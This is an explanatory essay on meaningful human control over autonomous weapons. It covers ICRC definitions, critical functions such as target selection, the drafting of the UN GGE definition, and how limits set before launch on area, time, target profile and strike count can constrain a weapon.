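# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems: critical functions and the limits of parameters set in advance

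## Autonomous weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Advocates of meaningful human control demand that people keep real control over decisions to use force, including force applied by such weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, and diplomats at the United Nations have argued over it and possible substitutes for more than a decade. Similar demands now arise in medicine and the courts, where software can help decide a diagnosis or a prison sentence.

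Autonomous weapons are not new and need not contain artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts landmines as a crude example because whoever steps on the mine sets it off, and the soldier who buried it does not choose who that will be. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also lists close-in weapon systems, such as the guns warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike. The ICRC's definition excludes drones that only steer themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that only helps a person decide.

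### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to use a loitering munition to keep enemy tanks off a stretch of road. Before launch, the crew loads a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the system treats as a target. The profile might combine a tank's shape, engine heat and usual speed. The crew also sets where the munition may search and for how long. Once someone activates it, the munition can strike without further human action.

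As the drone circles, its sensors record light and heat from the ground, and its software compares the readings with a target profile. When a reading matches, the drone dives and explodes.

The commander knew what type of object the drone would look for, roughly where, and until when, but not which vehicle would trigger the strike, exactly when or where, or who would be standing next to it. For the ICRC, this separates autonomous weapons from others, whose users choose to apply force to a specific target at a specific time and place.

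The sensor can give a false reading, the software can fail, and the munition can miss. Even with better sensors, the profile can be a poor stand-in for a lawful target. For example, a tank can still match the profile when its crew is trying to surrender.

According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far typically used these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions and widen the range of targets.

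### In, on and off the loop

Writers on the subject describe the operator's role in relation to a "loop" of sensing, choosing and firing. If the operator is in the loop, the drone over the road finds a tank and reports it, but strikes only once the operator approves. An operator on the loop supervises the drone, which will strike unless the operator stops it. An operator off the loop can neither approve nor stop a strike after the drone is activated. Under the definition above, a drone that must wait for approval is not an autonomous weapon, since it cannot attack without a further human act.

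These labels identify a person's position but give little indication of how much control that person has. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagined a poorly trained, uninformed operator who pushes a button every time a red light goes on. This operator is in the loop but, in Crootof's view, is a rubber stamp and probably a scapegoat. Supervision has the same weakness. At a UN consultation in May 2025, which Varella (2025) summarised in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch pointed out that a kill switch's value depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

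### Three rules for every attack

Whatever the weapon, the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) sets three main rules for attacks.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This is difficult because a target's status can change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry troops. The bus can be a lawful target during that time, but not if it has returned to purely civilian use before the strike, even though its shape and engine heat are the same.

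Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Flattening an inhabited apartment block to destroy one parked truck would break the rule. If the headquarters of an entire offensive were in the basement, competent lawyers might disagree about whether the attack was lawful. Article 36 has argued that nobody can say in general at what point the harm becomes excessive, and that deciding this in a given case takes moral judgement.

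Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing a weapon and method that limit the harm, and cancelling or suspending the attack if the facts turn out to be different. For example, a crew about to bomb a bridge must hold fire if it sees refugees starting to cross.

All three legal rules are addressed to people. Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued in 2016 that a machine programmed to fire at heat patterns common to armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the law, and that a commander has to judge beforehand whether running that process in that place will be lawful. The ICRC concludes from this that before activating a weapon, the user has to be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. For the drone over the road, the user would have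 to consider any vehicle that could match the profile in the coming hours and anyone who might be near it.

### Where the phrase comes from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had said this would be entirely legal provided the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. If both statements were British policy, the term "human control" was vague enough to cover an aircraft that fired without a human decision.

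Article 36 responded to this confusion in *Killer Robots* (2013), which asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that involved. The group observed that no one expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". In the group's view, the operator and the planners also need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the effects of the attack. A person must start the attack by a positive act, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Control must also apply to each individual attack, and it considered control no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require new consideration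 of the target and context.

The 2013 paper leaves more room for limits set in advance than the quoted sentence suggests. Article 36 acknowledged that ship-mounted anti-missile systems and certain munitions with sensor fuzes already attacked on their own. It also reported the usual defence of these weapons, that the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where, or for how long, it is switched on. It objected that the ministry had given no guidance on how to set such limits so that they guaranteed control. A well-informed commander who launches one tightly bounded attack might pass every test in the paper.

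Three years later, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Moyes and the researcher Heather Roff offered delegates at a UN meeting a simpler foundation with two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control.

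Both premises are hard to dispute, but they settle little. They rule out machines that operate without any human control and people who press a button without thinking, but leave open everything in between. Roff and Moyes intended this, and used the word "meaningful" mainly to signal that negotiators still had to work out what kind of control was necessary. Moyes preferred it to "appropriate", which seemed to tie the standard to particular contexts, and to "effective" or "sufficient", which concerned only outcomes.

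The two authors did take a firm position on one matter, that human control has to operate at the tactical level, attack by attack. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not control each strike in it, and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They worried about the word "attack", which the law does not define in practical terms. If a week-long hunt across a province counted as one attack, a single approval would cover dozens of strikes, and the commander would know almost nothing about the circumstances of any of them.

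### Why an undefined phrase caught on

By 2016 the phrase "meaningful human control" was widely used. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) used it to define fully autonomous weapons, as weapons that would select and engage targets without such control. Crootof found that the idea had wide support among states, but that they did not agree on what it meant. One state might require a human to approve each action, another might require only that a human be able to veto it, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control.

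Crootof thought that the vagueness helped. International law rests on the consent of states, and states find it easier to endorse a broad principle first and argue about its content later. They agreed that everyone has a right to life without agreeing about abortion or capital punishment. A loose standard also suits technology that is still changing, because it can rule out the extremes and leave room for argument about the rest. The law already had such standards, including the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Campaigners argued that this ban already covered anti-personnel landmines, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such. The phrase also appealed because it seemed to capture what was new and troubling about autonomous weapons, which people found very difficult to say given how many automatic weapons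 were already in use.

Crootof did want to rule out any reading of meaningful human control that would weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions. This warning was aimed at a 2014 definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. That definition required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, "active cognitive participation in the attack", and a means of stopping the attack quickly. Crootof objected that these conditions would outlaw many familiar weapons. Soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and a rock cannot be stopped once it is thrown. A precision-guided munition may also spare more civilians than a piloted bomber that gives its crew more control.

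The catapult and the rock are good arguments against requiring full awareness and a power to abort. They are weaker arguments against requiring participation, since a person who throws a rock has normally seen the target and chosen it. Crootof relied on a different case to argue against participation: the defensive system that has to engage an incoming threat before any human may know it exists. That case is strong, but it concerns emergencies measured in seconds, and it doesn't obviously apply to the drone that waits over a road for hours.

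### The question the UN talks left open

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that works by consensus. Its negotiators have moved from "meaningful human control" to a compromise phrase. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the consultation that Varella summarised, Austria and Belgium accepted the phrase but would have preferred to include the word "meaningful", and Australia backed it as a compromise. Brazil liked it because the control a weapon needs varies with the system, the surroundings and the mission. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed even this version. The United States argued that existing law does not require it and that states interpret such terms differently.

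Supporters of the older phrase have not objected strongly to the change. Human Rights Watch used both phrases side by side in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) and wrote that the choice of term matters less than the characterization. The ICRC was still calling for "meaningful human control" in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The call came after a conference that gave the experts until 2028 to draft an instrument and did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

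Neither phrase specifies when people must exercise control. In 2025 the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement beforehand. Germany answered that control will mostly come before selection and engagement. Human Rights Watch answered that it should come at the time of the attack, "not long before", because only then can anyone weigh the civilian harm of that attack against its military advantage. This leaves open whether it is enough for a person to set the limits within which a machine will act, or whether a person must also reason about the particular case.

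## Which functions of a weapon are critical, and why

When a person must exercise control over a weapon depends partly on which functions they must control. A modern weapon may steer itself, manage its own sensors, test itself for faults and report the damage after a strike, and most of these functions raise little concern. Since 2014 the ICRC has therefore focused less on a weapon's overall autonomy and more on its critical functions, which determine who or what it attacks.

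The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces the idea of critical functions to an expert meeting that the ICRC held in March 2014. A second meeting in 2016 brought together representatives of 20 states, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) gives its subject as the "Implications of Increasing Autonomy in the Critical Functions of Weapons". By 2018 Switzerland was telling the UN talks that the nature of the tasks a machine performed autonomously mattered, not "autonomy" as such.

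On this view, autonomy belongs to a task rather than to a whole machine. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) define operational autonomy as the capacity to carry out a task without a human operator stepping in. A thermostat that switches on a boiler has this capacity, so operational autonomy alone is not a reason for a treaty.

### From search to strike

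In 2014, the ICRC first listed four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it cut the list to two, selecting and attacking, by defining "select" broadly as searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking a target. It defined "attack" as intercepting, using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying the target.

The loitering munition over the road goes through all of these steps. It detects something when a patch of heat stands out from the ground, and identifies the patch when the software matches it to the profile of a tank. It selects the vehicle, in the narrow sense, when it commits to striking this one rather than another or none. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the munition can kill a farmer even if every later step works correctly.

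States have disagreed about which of these steps matter. In 2018 the United Kingdom distinguished detecting a target from selecting one, and held that detection by a machine did not raise the same concerns. Its example was Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships since 1980 and that searches, tracks and fires on its own. In the British view, Phalanx detects targets according to parameters set by its controller, but cannot detect and select them by its own reasoning.

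That argument sets such a high bar for selection that one of the best-known automatic weapons avoids the label. Recognition is also riskier than the argument implies. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a 2018 experiment in which a trained AI system correctly recognised a 3D-printed turtle. The researchers then altered the turtle's design in ways that people could not see, and the system classified the new object as a rifle. A weapon that made the same mistake about something a person was holding would have erred before it did anything the United Kingdom would call selection.

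### Three reasons, and three cases

Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons why selecting and engaging targets are critical functions while a drone's navigation is not. The law of armed conflict closely regulates how these functions are performed. The responsibility of individuals and states depends largely on these functions. They also involve moral choices that affect interests that ethics and law protect, such as life, physical integrity and housing.

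The autopilot of a surveillance drone holds a course without choosing whom to harm, and the rules on attacks barely cover how it does this. If the drone crashes into a house, investigators assigning responsibility will still want to know what the autopilot did and who built it. But the possibility of causing harm can't be enough to make a function critical, or nearly every function would be. The autopilot is not critical, because it plays no part in deciding that a person or a building may be attacked.

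Steering can be a critical function in other machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini count self-driving cars among the machines whose tasks may significantly affect protected interests, and a car that has to choose between braking and swerving on a busy street is navigating. Engineers could put similar software in a drone and a car, but whether it performs a critical function would depend on what is at stake when it runs.

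Missile defence is harder to classify. The law clearly applies, since someone has to make sure that the fast object approaching the ship is a missile and not an airliner. If the gun shoots down an airliner, responsibility will depend on how that target was selected and who allowed the gun to select it. But the moral choice is usually slight, because destroying an unmanned missile over open water kills nobody.

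The function is therefore critical even when a particular use of it is fairly safe, so states have a reason to examine how a missile defence system picks its targets and where its crew switches it on. It doesn't follow that they should ban such systems or require a person to approve every shot.

Software that draws up target lists raises the opposite difficulty, because it doesn't fire anything. Such a decision-support system might check whether a suspect's phone is at an address and then recommend the building to an analyst as a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, distinguish between a program that suggests several targets for a person to choose from and one that selects a target for a person to approve. A person makes the final decision in both cases, but in the second the program chooses the target.

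All three reasons apply to that choice. The law requires attackers to verify the target, responsibility for a mistaken strike depends on who verified the target and how, and the people in the building may die. Yet the software is not a weapon, because it cannot attack. The idea of critical functions was meant to define autonomous weapons, but a machine that is not a weapon can also perform a critical function.

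### Who selects the target?

Suppose an operator programs a weapon to look for mobile rocket launchers and sends it over a valley, where it finds and destroys one that the operator never saw. One could say that the operator selected the target by choosing the category, or that the weapon selected it by picking that particular launcher.

Sari finds both descriptions of selection inadequate. If selection includes choosing the category of target, people and machines share the task, so no weapon selects its targets entirely by itself. If selection means only finding an instance of that category, the machine does all of it, but the definition leaves out the human choice of category, without which the weapon would have nothing to look for.

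Military practice supports the broader meaning. In NATO's process for planned strikes, the alliance's political council approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Analysts then research individual candidates and consult lawyers, reviewers check the intelligence, and a commander ranks the remaining targets and approves a final list. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the listed target. Sari describes this whole process as selection, a gradual narrowing through several choices. Merel Ekelhof had pointed out in 2017 that "target selection" can refer either to this long deliberation or to a machine's recognition of a target, which helps explain why soldiers and campaigners can mean different things by the phrase.

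A deployed weapon takes over only the end of the targeting process. A crew can launch Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition designed to destroy air-defence radars, without knowing where any radar is. It flies to a chosen area, compares the radio emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, build the library and set how close a match must be, but the Harpy selects the particular radar it attacks.

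Sari counts that as real target selection, unlike firing an anti-radiation missile at a radar the operator has already found. That missile also homes in on emissions, but only to hit a chosen target more accurately. Sari also excludes landmines, because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off, without applying criteria or comparing alternatives.

The ICRC does count landmines as crude autonomous weapons, as the previous section described. It and Sari disagree because they use the word "select" differently. Sari takes it in its ordinary sense, which implies a choice among alternatives. The ICRC is concerned with weapons whose user does not know whom they will strike, and in that respect a mine is at least as troubling as a Harpy, even though it does not choose among targets.

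The law gives a strong reason to treat selection as more than choosing a category of target. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military, and Sari shows from the drafting history, military manuals and court decisions that this duty concerns specific people and objects. Even if rocket launchers are lawful targets and an operator has chosen them as a class, something must still determine whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević appealed his conviction, the judges held that the general character of an area could not establish that attacks there were lawful, and they required a case-by-case assessment.

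That leaves more to some weapons than to others. The Harpy recognises a radar by its hostile emissions, the feature that defines the category, so it has little to interpret. Sari compares it with a hypothetical use of another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250 bomb. A pilot normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari imagines sending one to find several kinds of vehicle at unknown locations. It would have to identify vehicles by learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, rank the candidates if it found several, and track one until impact. Both weapons select an instance of a category that a person defined, but the bomb has far more opportunity to select wrongly.

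Sari concludes that "select" should have a broad meaning that includes identification, and that negotiators should concentrate on which tasks people perform before activation and which they hand to the system. This describes targeting more accurately than treating selection as a single moment of choice. But if a council in Brussels, an analyst, a programmer and a drone all took part in selecting a tank, we learn almost nothing about control from knowing that people were involved. The last step, from a category of target to a particular tank, still needs separate attention.

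### What paragraph 25 settles

The UN experts spent years revising these verbs. In 2019 they listed "identification, selection or engagement", and the "or" suggested that autonomy in any one of the three might be enough. Later drafts used "and", then "and/or". In May 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, dropped "identify" on the grounds that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

Many delegations liked the shorter version, which left out identification, because it seemed to leave fewer loopholes. Others answered that identification is a separate phase and feared that without it the text would cover weapons the group had never meant to discuss. The ICRC, which had made identification part of selection ten years earlier, now proposed restoring it. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, recorded that delegates spent the final day of their September session on the ICRC's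 new wording, which defined identification as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a target profile. In December the GGE on LAWS restored the verb "identify" but left out the definition.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

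"Engaging" is the easiest term to interpret. It means applying force, and no delegation has proposed another meaning. Software that only recommends targets therefore does not qualify by itself. The added condition about loss of life is harder to apply. A Harpy aims at a radar, but the radar may have a crew. Phalanx normally destroys missiles with nobody aboard, but it can also fire at aircraft. Because the test in paragraph 25 is what a system is capable of, both could qualify even if a particular engagement killed no one.

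"Selecting" a target requires a decision as well as identification. A camera that recognises tanks identifies them, but it selects nothing until some part of the system designates one as a target. If selection requires a comparison between several candidates, a weapon that strikes the first match it finds might not count as selecting its target. Under Sari's broader reading it does, because the weapon also chooses between striking the object and leaving it alone.

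"Identifying" is the most ambiguous of the three verbs. In a 2025 paper quoted by Sari, the chair acknowledged that delegates were using it in several ways. It could refer to work done before activation, such as building a target profile. It could refer to what the machine does after activation, anything from matching an object against a stored profile to finding a new kind of target and judging whether it is lawful. Or it could mean simply recognising a target that a person had already picked.

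The meaning of "identify" matters because "and" now joins the verbs, so a weapon must perform all three functions to qualify. If identifying a target means judging it to be lawful, the Harpy does not qualify, because people judged hostile radars to be lawful targets before launch. Nearly every other weapon in service would also be excluded. If identifying means matching an object to a profile, the Harpy clearly qualifies. The group's June 2026 draft pointed towards the second meaning, because it stated that a system could still qualify when a person had determined the set of potential targets or their characteristics.

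The same draft excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This wording is meant to distinguish an instance from a category, but the distinction is hard to apply to groups. A commander who orders a strike on the six tanks parked beside a bridge has determined a group, while one who orders a strike on any tanks that cross the bridge before dark has described a category. An order to attack "the armoured column approaching the bridge" could be either, especially if other vehicles join the column after launch.

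Delegates were still adjusting this exclusion at the last session. Nigeria supported adding "specific" before "group of targets", according to a UN transcript. Another delegation, also recorded in a UN transcript, objected to a proposal to mention the moment of engagement. It argued that the essential question was who determined the target, and that once a person had done so, the critical judgement was already made. This argument is convincing for a bunker, which will still be a bunker an hour later, but less so for the ICRC's example of a bus carrying troops, which may be back in civilian use when the weapon arrives.

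In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that the phrase "operating together" may cover too much. The phrase addresses one delegation's worry at the UN talks that an earlier draft, which required an "integrated combination", would exclude systems whose parts work together without being physically joined. A later draft had referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari understood as the ones a weapon needs in order to work. On that reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it.

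A network of sensors and weapons has no clear boundary. One drone may find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm what it is, and the nearest launcher may fire. An hour later, different machines may do each job. Sari points out that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system, and that the word "capable" could cover equipment merely because it might one day send information to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to put ordinary sensors through the legal review they give new weapons. The chair maintained that the new wording ultimately means the same as the old.

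### Choices made before the weapon is launched

Paragraph 25 locates the critical functions in a system that can attack. In many operations, though, the decision that determines who dies may come earlier, when planners approve a kind of target or software nominates a building, and the pilot who later receives the coordinates may have little left to decide.

Delegations that wanted "and/or" between the verbs saw part of this problem. If a weapon must perform every function by itself to meet the characterisation, its makers can avoid it by assigning just one function to a person. That person might only need to approve each target the machine proposes, without really considering any. Opponents of "and/or" reasonably worried that the looser wording could cover homing missiles and other weapons that armed forces already use lawfully.

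Sari accepts the concern about token approval but does not think "and/or" would fix it. Whichever function people keep, they are in effect choosing targets in advance for a machine to hit, so the exclusion for specific targets would still apply. Sari again proposes reading "select" broadly, so that a person's approval at the end does not make all of selection a human function.

This helps only if the approval doesn't also count as "intervention by a human being", and paragraph 25 sets no minimum for how much thought an intervention must involve. It helps even less with software at headquarters. Sari distinguishes decision-support systems from weapons because at least one human decision separates their output from the use of force, but recognises that some may reduce the operator's role to confirmation. Yasmin Afina, whose doctoral thesis Sari cites, has objected that focusing on lethal autonomous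 weapons is too narrow, since other uses of AI in targeting raise just as many legal questions.

There are good reasons not to answer the objection by calling all such software a weapon, because the software has no physical effect of its own and a definition that covered every source of information would soon include satellites, phone records and weather stations. But Amoroso and Tamburrini's three reasons apply whether or not a machine carries explosives. If a program's recommendation in practice settles who will be attacked, the program performs a critical function, and the person who approves the recommendation needs real control over that choice. The definition of an autonomous weapon can stay narrow as long as nobody assumes that only systems that meet it need human control.

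The objection can become a defence of autonomous weapons when people, rather than software, make the early choices. Commanders, lawyers and engineers decide what a Harpy may attack long before it finds a radar, so one could argue that they have already exercised the control that matters. They have not determined whether any particular object is a lawful target, but they can greatly reduce the number of wrong objects the weapon can hit through their choice of target profile, search area and search time.

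## How limits set before launch control a weapon

Armed forces already rely heavily on limits set in advance. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, found that every existing autonomous weapon lets a person determine where, when and for how long it operates, what types of target it may attack, and under what conditions. Crews also control the surroundings, for example by radioing civilian ships and aircraft to keep away while an air-defence system is on.

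Apart from landmines, these weapons also had human supervisors, so their record can't show how well the limits would work alone. In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that limits alone can be enough for a commander to keep meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can watch or stop after launch. The commander does this by ruling out unwanted outcomes beforehand, until what the weapon can still do is close to what the commander intends.

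### Range, payload and self-deactivation

Hardware gives the firmest guarantees because they do not depend on software recognising anything correctly. In Wood's examples, a weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without a visible-light camera cannot select people by race.

Another limit Wood counts is a timer that switches the weapon off an hour after launch, though he notes that a malfunction could stop it from working. A battery that lasts an hour is a better guarantee, because a timer can fail while the weapon is still able to fly. According to SIPRI, some existing weapons also deactivate or destroy themselves when they end up in a situation they were not programmed for.

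### Place and time

Within the weapon's range, its users can choose where and when it will search. Wood compares this with throwing a grenade into a building. The grenade cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the soldier throwing it has to decide beforehand whether using it in that building at that moment is acceptable.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine, which is also big, loud and heavy. Wood argues that armies can still use the weapon without waiting for better software. They can keep it away from farmland and active building sites, or send it over the fields at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be.

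Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) adds that the legal rule of distinction mainly governs how people use weapons, not which weapons they own. Using the anti-tank weapon near construction vehicles might break the rule, but might not if destroying the tanks was critical, no other available weapon could tell targets apart better, and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. Limits on where and when a weapon is used can therefore leave a known risk to civilians, which the commander has to justify.

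A hypothetical example shows how much these limits can reduce the danger to civilians. Suppose that two tractors an hour pass through each square kilometre of a farming district, and that the weapon would mistake every one for a tank. It would encounter about 100 tractors if it searched ten square kilometres for five hours, but about four if it searched two square kilometres for one hour. At night, if only one tractor passes through each square kilometre every twenty hours, the shorter search would encounter about one tractor in every ten missions. Together, the limits on area, duration and time of day would reduce the danger to farmers a thousandfold without improving the weapon's ability to recognise tanks.

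The result depends on how accurate the traffic estimate is. If the harvest has begun and farmers are working through the night, the weapon may encounter four tractors again.

### The target profile

The target profile limits which types of object the weapon can strike. Wood suggests that users can require several sensors to agree before the weapon strikes, and choose the combination to suit the location. On soft ground, a tank may cause so little vibration that the weapon never finds a match, so a crew might switch off the seismic sensor there. Where tanks and bulldozers share the roads, the crew might add a camera to tell them apart, unless it expects fog or smoke. The crew can also raise the confidence required for a match, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never strike.

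With a stricter profile, the weapon will miss more real tanks. The benefit depends on the sensors making different mistakes. Radar, sound and vibration may all indicate a tank when the object is a bulldozer, so requiring all three to agree does little to protect its driver. A camera that responds to shape or markings could protect the driver much better. If it correctly rejected nine out of ten tractors in the calculation above, the night-time risk would fall from one tractor in ten missions to one in a hundred.

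The choice of target matters even more than the choice of sensor. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, partly because the legal status of these objects is unlikely to change between launch and strike. They are also easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed could easily match trucks full of fleeing civilians.

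### The number of engagements

A limit on the number of strikes reduces the harm a mistake can do when the other limits have failed to prevent it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worried that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. A munition with one warhead can strike only once, which avoids this danger and also meets Roff and Moyes's demand that a weapon not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

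Wood notes another advantage of limiting a weapon to one strike. A weapon that keeps firing may be unable to recognise wounded soldiers, whom it must not attack. With only one strike, it cannot go on to kill someone it has wounded.

Critics of autonomous weapons accept part of this reasoning. The ICRC (2022) recommends limits on duration, area and scale, partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". A commander who sends one munition to a small area for ten minutes can predict fairly well what it will hit. But the ICRC also asks for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene, so it does not treat these limits as a substitute for an operator.

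### Who writes the rules

Most of these limits are rules that people set before the weapon starts searching. In *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* (The Conversation, 2016), Sean Welsh called this stage the policy loop and distinguished it from the firing loop, in which the weapon carries out the rules. The usual labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "off the loop" describe only the firing loop.

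The American Patriot air-defence system, as Welsh described it, has people in both loops. Programmers enter the targeting rules, Patriot selects targets by those rules, and an operator presses a button before it fires. An anti-tank mine has people only in the policy loop, since nobody confirms the explosion or can cancel it. Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, has people in neither loop, because it makes its own rules about whom to fight.

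Wood adopts the distinction and argues that meaningful human control depends on the policy loop. Welsh, by contrast, thought that people should ideally be in both loops whenever the pace of battle permits, though he accepted naval and anti-tank mines as exceptions. A drone that waits over a road for hours would probably need an operator under Welsh's standard but not under Wood's.

A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which did not represent the organisation's position, offered a more basic reason to count rules written earlier as human control. People write a weapon's software, so the software embodies a decision process that people defined, even if a soldier on the spot would have used a different one. On this view, a commander who considers using an autonomous weapon is choosing between a decision that a person makes during the attack and a process that people specified earlier and a machine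 executes, rather than between a human decision and a machine decision.

This is a useful correction to talk of machines deciding who lives and dies, but it shows only that the control is human, not that it is any good. Carelessly written software with no limits would also embody human decisions, and the engineer who wrote it may know nothing about the village where an army uses it. The post's author took meaningful control to mean whatever measures would keep an operation within the law and the commander's intent, and accepted that software would not always be enough and that some operations might need a great deal of direct human involvement.

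### Extending a person's will

Horowitz and Scharre distinguished two views of meaningful human control. Some people see it as a way to make weapons comply with existing law. Others take a "maximalist" position, that a weapon without such control should be illegal even if it complied with every rule. Careful limits might satisfy the first group. Wood tries to answer the second as well, by asking whose will the weapon carries out.

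Wood starts with the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it turns the heating and cooling on and off without further input from him. He considers the temperature under his control because the thermostat does what he intended when he set it.

Wood then imagines a smarter thermostat, which measures how warm he feels and learns to allow for his clothes and the sunshine. He can set it only early in the morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. The cold could make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. Wood concludes that he controlled the thermostat all along and forgot about his colleague. He directs the example at theorists who require machines to respond to moral reasons.

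Wood applies the same reasoning to a commander who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, D-14, and launches an autonomous weapon to do it. The commander does not know which vehicles are there, but the weapon strikes each one because the commander wanted all of them destroyed. Wood calls such a weapon a will-extending system. It remains one even if it hits a bulldozer that it mistook for a tank, an error the commander knew was possible and tried to make less likely by attacking at night. Wood does require the commander to be competent, which means understanding the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it may do and to set limits that narrow the possibilities.

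With a will-offloading system, by contrast, people hand the willing itself over to the machine. Wood's main example is decision-support software that recommends targets. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon responsibly has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, including which bystanders might be present and which limits would protect them. An analyst who receives a recommendation starts thinking only after the software has framed the choice, and may defer to it. Wood thinks analysts who defer no longer have meaningful control, even if they formally approve every strike. He adds that not all decision-support software has this effect, and that design and training make a large difference.

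If Wood is right, an operator who is off the loop can have more control than one who is in it. But this conclusion comes from comparing a careful commander with a passive analyst. A commander who launched an autonomous weapon on its default settings, without considering what they meant, would also have offloaded the decision.

### The charge of a ban in disguise

If people can exercise control beforehand, a rule that requires it during every attack may demand too much. Wood calls such a rule a "ban in disguise". By definition, nobody could use an autonomous weapon while obeying a rule that a person must intervene in each engagement. Wood criticizes, among others, Article 36 and Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which also insists on control over individual attacks.

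Wood's main objection is that the rule would prohibit too many other systems. It would ban anti-missile guns on ships and active protection systems, which destroy rockets just before they hit a vehicle, because both often have to fire before a person could decide anything. It would also ban defensive cyber tools that have to act without oversight. It might even prohibit some weapons that are not autonomous. If each warhead that strikes something counts as an individual attack, a munition that releases several warheads at different targets could break the rule, because whoever fired it cannot foresee the exact conditions when the warheads separate.

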